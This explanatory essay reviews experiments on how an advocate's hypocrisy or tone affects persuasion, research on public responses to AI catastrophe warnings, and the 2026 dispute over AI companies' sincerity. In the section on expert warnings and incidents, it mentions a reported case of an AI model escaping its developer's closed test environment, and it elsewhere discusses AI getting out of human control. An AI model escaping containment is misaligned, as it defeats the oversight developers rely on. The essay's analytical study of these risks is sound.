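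People may dislike a speaker without rejecting what he stands for. Within each half of the experiment with 255 students, those most critical of vegetarians were also the most supportive of eating meat. But the half who thought about being judged before rating vegetarians rated them more harshly and still ended up slightly less supportive of eating meat than the other half (4.92 against 5.15 out of 7). Minson and Monin suggest that once people had "shot the messenger", they felt less need to defend themselves against the message. They hadn't predicted this result, and the raw difference between the halves was not statistically significant, so it is only a hint.

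Fear of seeming hypocritical or preachy can keep speakers quiet about what they do. Faunalytics' *U.K. Politicians Hesitate To Show Off Low-Carbon Behaviors* summarizes interviews with 19 British members of parliament in 2019. About two-thirds said they tried to reduce their carbon footprints, but only two publicized this to set an example. Some worried that journalists would try to catch them slipping up, and some that voters would feel lectured. The interviewees were a small group of volunteers, and voters might react less harshly than they feared.

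### When costly action persuades people

There is also good evidence that advocates persuade more people when they make the sacrifice they recommend. *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* (Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, 2018) starts from a theory about how people learn from each other. A man who tells you that a wild mushroom is safe might be mistaken or lying, but if he eats it in front of you, you can be much more confident that he believes it, because he would be risking poisoning if he didn't. In this theory, such actions are *credibility-enhancing displays*.

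Researchers tested this in a campaign that promoted home solar panels in Connecticut between 2012 and 2015. Each town had a volunteer "solar ambassador" who encouraged other residents to take part, and about a third of the ambassadors installed panels themselves through the campaign. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Doing good by doing right*, those ambassadors recruited nearly 63% more people than the others. A draft of the research paper put the figure at 38%, so the size of the difference depends on the analysis.

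The ambassadors who chose to install panels may also have been keener and worked harder. To deal with this, Kraft-Todd and colleagues used the fact that some ambassadors' roofs were unsuitable for panels because of their structure or shade. Roof suitability has nothing to do with enthusiasm, so it affects who installs panels a little like a coin toss would. When they used only the differences in installation that came from roof suitability, an ambassador with panels brought in about 27 more installations per town than one without, though the estimate is imprecise (probably between 10 and 45).

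Experiments with random assignment followed. In the first, 200 people read about an ambassador who had or hadn't installed panels, then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to install them. The average rating was 5.06 if he had installed them and 3.97 if he hadn't (d = 0.75). A third experiment, with 1,206 people, tested four other unusual behaviours, including wearing a face mask when ill and replacing a lawn with more sustainable plants. The advocate's example helped there too, but less (d = 0.33).

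The second experiment is the most informative because it separated what the ambassador did from what he believed. The 399 participants also learned that someone had overheard him speaking in confidence, either praising home solar power or dismissing it. They were much more willing to install panels if he privately believed in them (5.20 against 2.40), but only slightly more willing if he had installed them himself (4.00 against 3.60).

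An ambassador who had no panels but privately believed in them produced an average of 4.89, while one who had panels but privately thought them useless produced 2.46. The first was a hypocrite by most people's standards, but he was about twice as persuasive on this scale. Kraft-Todd and colleagues conclude that people use a speaker's actions mainly as a clue to what he thinks. Real audiences rarely hear a speaker's private opinions, so they have to rely on his actions.

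The solar experiments and the ones on vegetarians may be compatible partly because they measured different things. Minson and Monin measured how much people liked a group that seemed to judge them, and Kraft-Todd and colleagues measured whether people would copy an advocate. A person can find a vegetarian irritating and still believe she is sincere. The solar campaign also promoted something that very few households had, so residents without panels had little reason to feel guilty.

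### Do people doubt the warning, or only ignore the advice?

If a speaker's actions are a clue to his beliefs, people who see him ignore his own advice might reasonably become less sure of the danger. Sparkman and Attari mention this possibility for climate change. When smoke comes into a room and nobody else reacts, people often assume there is no emergency, and an advocate who does nothing may likewise give the impression that the problem isn't urgent.

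How much doubt is reasonable depends on what a sincere person would do. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that a man believes his own claim that a mushroom is safe, so the odds are 4 to 1. He then refuses to eat it. If 5% of sincere people would refuse and 95% of insincere people would, the new odds are:

4 × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.21

That is a 17% chance that he believes it. Now suppose you are equally confident that a climate scientist believes her warnings, and you learn that she flew to a conference. Perhaps 60% of scientists who believe that warming is dangerous would fly, and 90% of those who don't:

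4 × (0.60 / 0.90) ≈ 2.7

Even after the flight, there is still about a 73% chance that she is sincere. The figures are invented, but they show why the flight is weak evidence of insincerity. Staying at home would be a sacrifice and would have almost no effect on the climate, so she can be very worried and still fly. It seems stronger evidence of insincerity when an AI company keeps building what it warns about, as when someone calls a mushroom poisonous and then eats it, unless the company has another reason to continue.

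Even strong evidence that a speaker is sincere doesn't show that he is right. For example, someone who eats a wild mushroom to prove that it is safe may have misidentified the species.

The experiments can't establish whether people became less sure of the danger, because of what they measured. The credibility scale that Attari and colleagues used has six statements, and the first is "I believe that the researcher's behavior is consistent with their advice." Participants who had just read that the researcher ignored his own advice would naturally disagree, and their disagreement lowered his credibility score. If everyone had moved from strong agreement to strong disagreement on that statement alone, the score would have fallen by:

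2 × (4 / 24) ≈ 0.33

Here 2 is the length of the scale from −1 to +1, 4 is the largest possible change on one statement, and 24 is the largest possible change on all six. The actual fall was 0.44, so a large part of it might only reflect that participants had understood the story, although we can't tell how much from the published averages. Other statements, about whether the researcher was sincere and gave good advice, come closer to what people usually mean by credibility. None of the six is about whether what he said about the climate was true.

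Sparkman and Attari did include a statement on this, "I believe the information Katherine Branner told me is true", but they combined it with the other six and didn't report the answers separately. Even separate answers would be hard to interpret, because the information included the cost of the electricity package and details of her own life.

The other outcomes measure belief less directly. The solar experiments measured people's stated willingness to install panels, and someone might decline because the ambassador's reluctance suggested that panels were a bad deal. That would be a reasonable doubt about a factual claim, but the claim is about a product's benefits, not a danger.

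One set of experiments suggests that people can condemn a hypocrite without changing their own behavior. Niella, Navajas and Deroy (2025), in *Climate Hypocrisy Attacks Are Bipartisan, but Their Impact Is Unequal*, showed 706 Americans social media posts about politicians who had harmed the environment, for example by promoting fossil fuels. Participants judged the same actions more harshly when the politician had also called for climate protection (2.83 against 3.49 on a scale from "absolutely wrong" to "absolutely right"). But whether or not the politician had made such a call, participants gave about the same amount to an environmental charity when they divided an imaginary $100, knowing that the researchers would actually carry out one participant's choice. The charity had no connection with the politicians, which may be why the accusation of hypocrisy did not affect donations.

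The tendency to judge hypocrites more harshly was weaker among people who strongly supported climate policies, so an accusation of hypocrisy probably does the most damage with listeners who already had doubts. Attari and colleagues had earlier measured credibility instead, and found large effects both among people who cared about climate change and among those who cared less.

The 2019 study collected some data on belief. After reading about the invented researcher's energy bill, participants also said whether they thought climate change was happening. Attari and colleagues treated the answers as a background opinion that might explain how credible participants found him, and didn't report whether the bill affected the answers. They published their data, so anyone could check. It wouldn't be surprising if the bill had no effect, because most Americans had made up their minds about climate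 change long before the study. Listeners who know little about a danger and can't judge the evidence have more reason to go by what the speaker does.

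## What have experiments on AI warnings found?

No published experiment appears to have tested how a moralizing tone affects people's response to a warning about AI by comparing a plain risk claim with the same claim plus blame or shame. Researchers have instead varied the danger, the evidence for it, the person giving the warning, or the emotion the warning expresses. Kodapanakkal and colleagues gave people moral arguments against hiring algorithms, but none of their participants read about a catastrophe.

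The existing experiments still show how easily a message of any kind changes what the public thinks about AI. A few compare different wordings. Others bear on whether to cite worried experts or describe something that has already happened, a choice many speakers face.

### Do warnings of catastrophe change people's minds?

Critics of catastrophic warnings often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups each saw five headlines, about either catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style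 of the *New York Times*, deliberately removing most differences in tone so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a 5-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a 10-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, about 3% of the scale. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, so three or four would be expected to look significant at the 5% level by chance even if the headlines had no effect (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). After they corrected for this, the increases on the 5-point scale remained significant, but the one on the 10-point scale did not.

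The question was also ambiguous. It asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, and a person can think AI could cause a catastrophe without expecting one. Hoes and Gilardi noticed that the question might mix different judgments, so they later asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be.

The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings of *immediate* harms. If the critics were right, the changes would be negative.

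| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Could it be chance, after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | Yes |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | Yes |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | Yes |
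| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | Yes |

Only one of the seven changes was negative, and it did not appear again in the third and largest experiment. People thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones, whichever headlines they saw.

Longer texts may have a larger effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026) asked 97 Americans for their opinions before and after they read a packet the researchers called "Doomsday", which contained excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other large harms. One excerpt compares AI with nuclear weapons and calls for immediate action "with the clock ticking", so the packet combined alarm with a claim about what should be done.

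Afterwards, people thought AI's effect on society was less positive. The *Bayes factor*, which measures how many times better the data fit a real change than no change, was about 147,000. People also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of about 37. They did not assign more responsibility to developers for harm caused by AI, and their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed. The data were inconclusive about whether opinions had changed on the risk of humans losing control of AI, the main subject of many catastrophic warnings.

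The result on safety testing is weaker than it looks. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing and loss of control before and after the reading. If one set was easier to agree with, that alone could create or hide a change. They used the same single question about AI's effect on society both times, so that result is more reliable.

Very short messages seem to do little. Bingaman and colleagues (2021) showed people a single sentence warning that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", along with a picture. Of those who saw it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who got no message. Another team suspected one sentence was too little to change anyone's mind, so in May 2024 they gave Americans mock news articles of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI. These articles considerably influenced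 readers' beliefs about AI and their support for developing it, but the risks described were mostly everyday ones, such as students never learning to write well.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found similarly changeable opinions among 2,142 Americans. People who read positive messages about AI's effect on the environment became more optimistic about it and less supportive of regulation. Opinions about AI seem easier to shift than opinions about climate change, where a frightened scientist's blog post did not measurably change how people saw the risk. If so, tone could matter more for AI than the climate experiments suggest, though nobody has shown that these shifts last beyond the survey.

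### Frightening, hopeful and moral wording

The closest thing to an experiment on tone is Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, which she summarizes in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that AI is advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe if somebody misuses it or it gets out of control. One focused only on the risks, another emphasized promising work on reducing them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

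The frightening article raised people's estimates of existential risk from AI the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% gave the risk the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of the control group. Readers also found the frightening article less credible, which offset part, but not all, of its effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article were also more inclined to think that regulation would work. This fits research finding that frightening health messages work better when they assure people that the recommended action will help. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

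Roniger wrote only one article for each emotion, and the articles differed in content as well as feeling. An article about promising safety work gives readers a reason to worry less, whatever its tone. She also cautions that she tested many things without firm hypotheses. She did not design the articles to vary in blame, so the results concern alarm rather than moralizing.

In their main comparison, Hou and colleagues changed only the wording, not the facts. Another 718 people read about either chatbots' underlying models or recommendation systems, such as Netflix's. Some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and others that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The two versions had nearly the same effect. When the researchers combined the results for both technologies, the data favoured no difference on 12 of 13 outcomes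 and were inconclusive on the other.

Hou and colleagues suggest that people may respond more to the substance of a text than to its style. This agrees with O'Keefe and Hoeken's finding that most choices in writing a message have small effects. But describing a machine as thinking doesn't accuse the reader of anything, so a moralizing tone could still have a larger effect.

Some moral statements about AI are popular and others aren't. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, and showed them quotations from public figures without the speakers' names:

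- 60% of voters agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work".
- 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI is operating "to install a rich and powerful elite" and works to undermine America.
- 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is "a moral obligation", and 31% disagreed.

Two statements that made no moral claim, one about scientific progress and one about cutting red tape, got 38% and 35% agreement. Moral language evidently doesn't make a statement popular or unpopular by itself. Hawley's statement has the most blame in it, and fewer people agreed with it than with the Pope's, but the two also make different claims. Agreeing with a quotation also doesn't show that it changed anyone's mind. The Pope's demand applies to AI developers, so most voters could endorse it without giving anything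 up. AI engineers might have answered differently.

The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, tested messages about biased AI on 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. For *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), it also used group discussions to try out moral arguments based on fairness, civil rights, justice and human rights. It now advises communicators to move away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harm. That advice arguably covers accusations that companies are gambling with our lives, as well as predictions of certain doom. But the messages were about bias, and the advice may not apply to warnings of catastrophe, where the size of the danger is in dispute.

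### Which dangers make people want to act?

People can believe a warning without doing anything about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote the 18 messages, three each about jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

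Each respondent saw four of the 18 messages at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times, so each person saw each message about three times. This method, called *maximum difference scaling*, forces people to choose, which helps because many people will call everything important if a survey lets them.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, which worked consistently regardless of wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came third. Existential risk came last of the six subjects overall, and was worst or second-worst for most demographic groups. It did somewhat better among people aged 18 to 24, ranking fourth.

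Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public", but their method can't quite show that. The study ranked messages against each other without a control group, so it can't show whether any given message persuaded people. It also didn't measure belief. The catastrophe headlines that Hoes and Gilardi tested did raise people's assessment of the danger. The two results are compatible, because those people might still rather sign a petition about jobs.

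The messages also used different tactics, such as describing a risk, telling a short story, or citing what other people think, but the subject mattered more than the tactic. Within the two most popular subjects, messages that described a risk did better than stories or appeals to consensus. Each subject had only three messages, though, so a single bad one could lower the subject's average. This happened to mental health because of a line about an AI therapist who left somebody unsure what was real.

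Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that warnings of extinction did so badly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for these mechanisms in the case of AI. The first explanation fits poorly with research on health messages, where frightening content usually persuades better than milder content. The third fits the success of warnings about jobs and children, which are familiar worries.

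Another possibility is that people take the danger seriously but think something else matters more. In a 2023 survey, 26% of Americans disagreed with a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that their most common reason, mentioned by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other priorities were more important. Climate change came up particularly often.

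Even the messages that tested best might not lead to much action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw the threat to them as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues still recommend that campaigners start with jobs and children, in the hope that laws on testing and liability will also reduce catastrophic risks. They concede that such a campaign might achieve only minor measures, such as age limits for chatbots.

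### Changing minds at a public talk

One result in this research comes from a public lecture at Harvard in March 2026, where Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. After a 13-minute talk, Soares took questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for about 35 minutes, then questions from the audience.

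Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at the start and end of the event. They asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two answers they could match, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

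The median overstates the change. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median is the middle respondent's answer, so it could only stay at 50% or jump to 70% or more, and a few changed answers could make it jump. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents chose the same range both times.

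People who knew less about the subject changed their answers more. The table leaves out the one respondent who had heard nothing about it before.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
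| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Something about the evening probably changed people's answers. Little else happened to them in the hour or so between surveys, and 29 people raised their estimates while only 6 lowered them. If people had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split that lopsided would occur about once in 8,500 tries.

But without a control group, the survey can't show what caused the change. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, although the survey was anonymous. Others may have changed their answers because they had spent an hour thinking about the question. Asking the same questions before and after a talk on another subject would have shown how much answers change anyway.

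Some people may also have left unconvinced and skipped the second survey. Of the 129 people who answered the first one, 40 had no matching second answer. If none of those 40 raised their estimates, the share who did would be 29 out of 129, or 22%, instead of 33%.

The audience also chose to be there, which limits how far the result applies to other people. People who go to an evening event about a book with that title are probably more open to its argument than most, and they started with a median estimate of 50%, against 5% in a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers a similar question. On the other hand, 42 of the 89 had already heard a great deal about the arguments or considered themselves experts, and the newcomers moved furthest, so an audience that knew less might move more. The survey gives no way to tell which matters more.

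Everyone heard the same event, so there is no way to separate the effects of Soares's arguments, his manner and Kestin's questions. A blunter or gentler speaker might have done better or worse.

### Expert warnings and real incidents

Speakers who can't prove that AI is dangerous often point to well-known people who think it is. Engagious, a commercial research firm, tried this approach in focus groups in July 2026 and replaced it in a second round in August. In these dial tests, conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened.

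Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the firm's first script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the three names with a simple account of a real incident in which an AI model escaped the closed environment where its developer was testing it. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, people then stopped dismissing future catastrophes as scaremongering.

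The result is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or any scores, and focus groups are usually too small to represent the public. The firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds. In the second round, it acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction, which may have headed off that objection. Without random assignment, the effect of the incident can't be separated from the effects of the other changes or of having different participants.

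Another change is relevant to moralizing. In the first round, the claim that AI is making people dumber did poorly because people who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber. Engagious replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which did much better. The first claim reflects badly on the listener, while the second reflects badly mainly on the technology. That may be why people preferred the second, although they may just have thought the first was false.

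Participants in the first round also supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. These included requiring companies to report incidents and to have a way of switching AI off in a crisis. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. So a speaker who wants a particular law may not need to convince people of the risk of extinction first.

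Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025, analyzed by Trippenbach and colleagues, show a similar contrast between expert warnings and events. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed rare. They peaked in May 2023, when leading AI scientists and executives signed the statement about extinction, and an international summit on AI safety later that year had little effect. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose alongside news coverage of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues note that search data is volatile, and the news was about a different danger. The searches suggest that events get people interested in regulating AI, not that events make people believe AI could cause human extinction.

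Stories about individuals may work for a related reason. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about harm from AI. All the stories increased concern, but those about a single identifiable victim increased it more than those that gave statistics. Readers found the stories about individuals more vivid, which statistically accounted for the difference.

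An incident can also be a better reason to believe a warning. Most listeners can't judge whether Amodei is right about the future, but they can understand that an AI system has already done something its developer tried to prevent. This shows that such escapes are possible, but not how often they will happen or whether one will end in catastrophe, and a vivid example can easily persuade people of more than it proves. Trippenbach and colleagues note that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, but still recommend using vivid examples.

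The most careful comparison of testimony with other evidence is about climate change. In *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust*, Kim (2025) randomly assigned 1,435 Americans to read one of several articles. Two kinds of article predicted that rising seas would flood Miami Beach and ended with the same paragraph. The *testimonial* kind quoted climate scientists and appealed to the authority of organizations such as NASA. The *demonstrative* kind explained how scientists measure sea level with tide gauges and satellites and use the measurements to make forecasts. A control group read about the Nobel Prizes.

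Kim then asked people to rate how far they accepted the predictions on a scale from 1 to 7. Compared with the control group, acceptance was about 0.7 points higher after the testimonial article and 0.9 points higher after the demonstrative one. The difference between the two articles has an effect size (d) of only about 0.13, so citing experts raised acceptance nearly as much as the fuller explanation did.

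Demonstration had a larger advantage among people who had less trust in scientists beforehand. The advantage was 0.31 points for those with low trust and 0.15 for those with average trust, and it disappeared for those with high trust. Engagious saw something similar when well-known names failed with conservatives in its focus groups, although those names belonged to company bosses, while Kim's low-trust participants distrusted scientists.

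Reactance may explain part of the difference. People who read the demonstrative article felt less threat to their freedom, by 0.32 points, and each point of felt threat went with 0.20 points less acceptance:

0.32 × 0.20 ≈ 0.06

That is about a third of the 0.2-point advantage, though the true share could be smaller for the same reason as in the vaccine experiment. Telling people that experts agree seems to put slightly more pressure on them than showing them how the experts know. Readers did not find the demonstrative article significantly more credible, and neither kind of article changed their support for climate policies.

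Kim's results partly conflict with an earlier study by Kim and Liu (2024), in which people with no trust in climate scientists responded better to a message about scientific consensus than to one about causes. Kim suggests that the causal message had too little detail about methods, or that the two studies measured trust differently.

Kim's approach may be hard to copy in warnings about AI. Climate scientists can explain how they measure sea level and project it to 2050, but nobody has an equivalent method for calculating the chance that AI escapes human control. A speaker can describe what happened in a test or incident and how researchers found out, but predicting a catastrophe from that evidence still depends on argument and on trust in the person making it.

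## Are AI companies believed when they warn about their own product?

People usually suspect a company of playing down the dangers of what it sells. But some leaders and staff of AI companies say their product might kill everyone, and critics suspect them of playing the danger up. In the autumn of 2026 this became a public argument that lasted for weeks, while pollsters asked Americans how worried they were and how much they trusted the companies.

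### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, quotes him saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that improves itself until it is far more capable than people. Coxon also wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" the technology could wipe out everyone before the decade is over. He expected readers to be suspicious and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

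Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, backed him up, estimating a more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that figure "not unreasonable" when the British television programme *Newsnight* asked him about it on 9 September.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a long essay on the need to "pace the frontier", in which he called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* by the journalist Frank Landymore (2026). President Trump resisted a slowdown because he thought China would gain an advantage.

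In about a week, the public heard an accusation from someone who had just left, a probability estimate from an employee, and a recommendation from the boss. None of it was very new. Ball points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book about the danger in 2014, and Musk had signed an open letter calling for a pause in March 2023. Ball suspects that Coxon's posts had so much impact because people were already uneasy about how fast AI was changing their lives.

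### What critics accused the companies of

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that warnings of extinction help to sell AI. AI companies have spent vast sums that they can recover only if people use the technology for almost everything, so they need customers and investors to think it is extraordinarily powerful. He writes that a technology that could wipe out civilization can "surely handle some work emails". He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering selling shares to the public. Serazio thinks the warnings work as a sales pitch, "intentional or not", but he doesn't accuse anyone of lying and thinks the risks could also be real.

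The pitch probably works better on some audiences than others. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, published several months before Coxon resigned, argues that frightening talk puts off consumers but attracts investors, because it suggests that only a few companies can build the technology safely. Anthropic had raised $30 billion that February, although Axios offers no evidence that the warnings helped.

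*Criti-hype* is criticism of a technology that also advertises its power. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Ioan Marc Jones (2026) applies the term to Coxon and Hubinger. He complains that neither gave evidence and that journalists repeated their round numbers without asking for any. Jones does think rogue AI could build bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure, and he fears that exaggerated warnings will teach people to ignore these risks.

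To show that the industry has cried wolf before, Jones lists failed predictions by technology bosses, such as Bill Gates's claim in 2004 that spam would be gone within two years. He adds that none of the earlier alarms about AI has come true. That is a fair reason to doubt executives' forecasts in general, but it is weak evidence against a warning like Hubinger's. Suppose the risk really is 10% over ten years, spread evenly. The chance of getting through the first three years safely is then:

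0.9^(3/10) ≈ 0.97

If there is no risk, the chance of three quiet years is 1. Three quiet years are almost as likely if the risk is real, so they should hardly change anyone's estimate. People may still react as Jones fears, because most of them see a disaster that didn't happen as a false alarm.

Two other charges concern what the companies might gain politically. The first is that talk of extinction distracts from copyright theft, bias and environmental damage. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of this among readers, though they didn't test whether it distracts journalists or legislators. The second is *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape the rules in their own favour, for example through a safety law so expensive to comply with that only the largest firms could afford it.

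David Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, thinks the people giving the warnings are sincere but wrong, and not just hyping their product. Most of them, he argues, belong to the Rationalists, an online community devoted to clear thinking, whose members have talked each other into the same extreme conclusions. He calls them "ideologues" rather than impartial experts. Ball similarly writes that the industry as a whole spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men creating machines beyond ordinary understanding, and now seems to believe it. He also criticizes journalists for assuming that the people who make AI must know best what it will do.

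### Evidence that the worry is sincere

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (15 October 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander calls the charges of hype, distraction and regulatory capture all "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

His first point is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, as well as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for deep learning. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, the opposite of what the marketing theory predicts. Hinton is a slightly awkward example because he worked at Google until 2023, but he resigned to speak more freely.

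Alexander also lists people who gave up money to issue a warning. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions too. Karpf is less impressed by Coxon's sacrifice and expects him to find another well-paid job in AI safety almost immediately.

The second reason is that company leaders were worried about AI before they had companies. In October 2013, when he didn't work in technology, Amodei took part in a long discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the dangers of superintelligence. In a 2017 podcast, as an OpenAI employee, he said he hoped competing organizations could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body.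 Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

Alexander's third reason is that these plots would be "incredibly dumb". There is some support for this, as several AI chief executives privately told Axios that they feared a movement to ban AI by 2028. If the warnings are advertising, they risk encouraging such a movement.

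### What the reply leaves standing

Alexander gives strong evidence against the claim that the companies invented the danger to sell products, since Amodei can't have been promoting Anthropic in 2013, eight years before he helped to found it. The same evidence is strong against the idea that he took up the danger to distract from complaints about copyright and bias, since few people were making those complaints about AI developers at the time.

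Serazio's argument holds whatever a company's motive, because a sincere warning can still be good publicity. This gives listeners a reason not to treat the publicity as proof that the product is as powerful as its makers think, but no reason to think the warning is false.

The suspicion of regulatory capture also remains partly justified, because someone can sincerely fear a technology and still prefer rules that suit his own company, perhaps without noticing. If the leading companies all slowed down together, for instance, they would probably keep their lead over smaller rivals. Amodei's record shows that he wanted cooperation long before he had a lead to protect, which counts in his favour. That doesn't make any particular proposal fair, which people can judge by looking at who would have to comply and who would enforce it.

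Karpf's and Ball's arguments are weakened the least, because both already grant that the warners mean what they say. The 2013 discussion supports Karpf a little, since it places Amodei in conversation with Yudkowsky, a central figure among the Rationalists, from the beginning. The best reply to Karpf is that people outside that community are also concerned. Hinton and Bengio reached their views after long careers in mainstream computer science, and a survey of researchers who published at conferences would include many with no connection to Rationalism. Ball could answer that experts in building AI aren't necessarily experts in what it will do to society.

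### "Then why build it?"

Many listeners will find it hard to believe that a company fears its own product while it continues to build it. The dates and resignations that Alexander collects don't resolve this doubt. If anything, they make the decision to build harder to explain, because a man who has worried about superintelligence since 2013 was already worried when he started a company to build it.

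Amodei has an answer, which Axios summarizes. He argues that a responsible company should reach the most powerful AI ahead of less careful rivals, and build it with strong guardrails. The argument assumes that somebody will build it anyway. Here is how it might work, with invented figures. Suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe if a careless company gets there first, and 10% if a careful one does. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20%. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, the risk is:

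0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%

So joining makes the world safer, even though the company is building something that it believes has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe. But another competitor may also make everyone hurry. If the extra haste raises both risks by half, to 15% and 30%, the result is:

0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 30% = 22.5%

Under the second calculation, the careful company has made things worse by joining. Coxon's complaint that the companies are "racing" fits that calculation, so he and Amodei could agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether Anthropic should exist.

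The answer also depends on the company being more careful than its rivals, which can be true of at most one of them. Yet Karpf remarks that each of the leaders has convinced himself that the fate of humanity rests on his company getting there first, and before China.

Amodei's call for a joint slowdown is at least consistent with his answer. If the reason to build quickly is that others will, an agreement that slows everyone would remove much of that reason. Karpf doubts that such an agreement would last, because he expects the companies to drop any promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient. He also objects to letting an industry regulate itself. Jones raises a different inconsistency. He says the companies keep their training data secret and can't explain how their systems work, which makes the risks harder to reduce. Fear of careless rivals explains why a company would build fast, but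 it explains secrecy only where disclosure would help those rivals.

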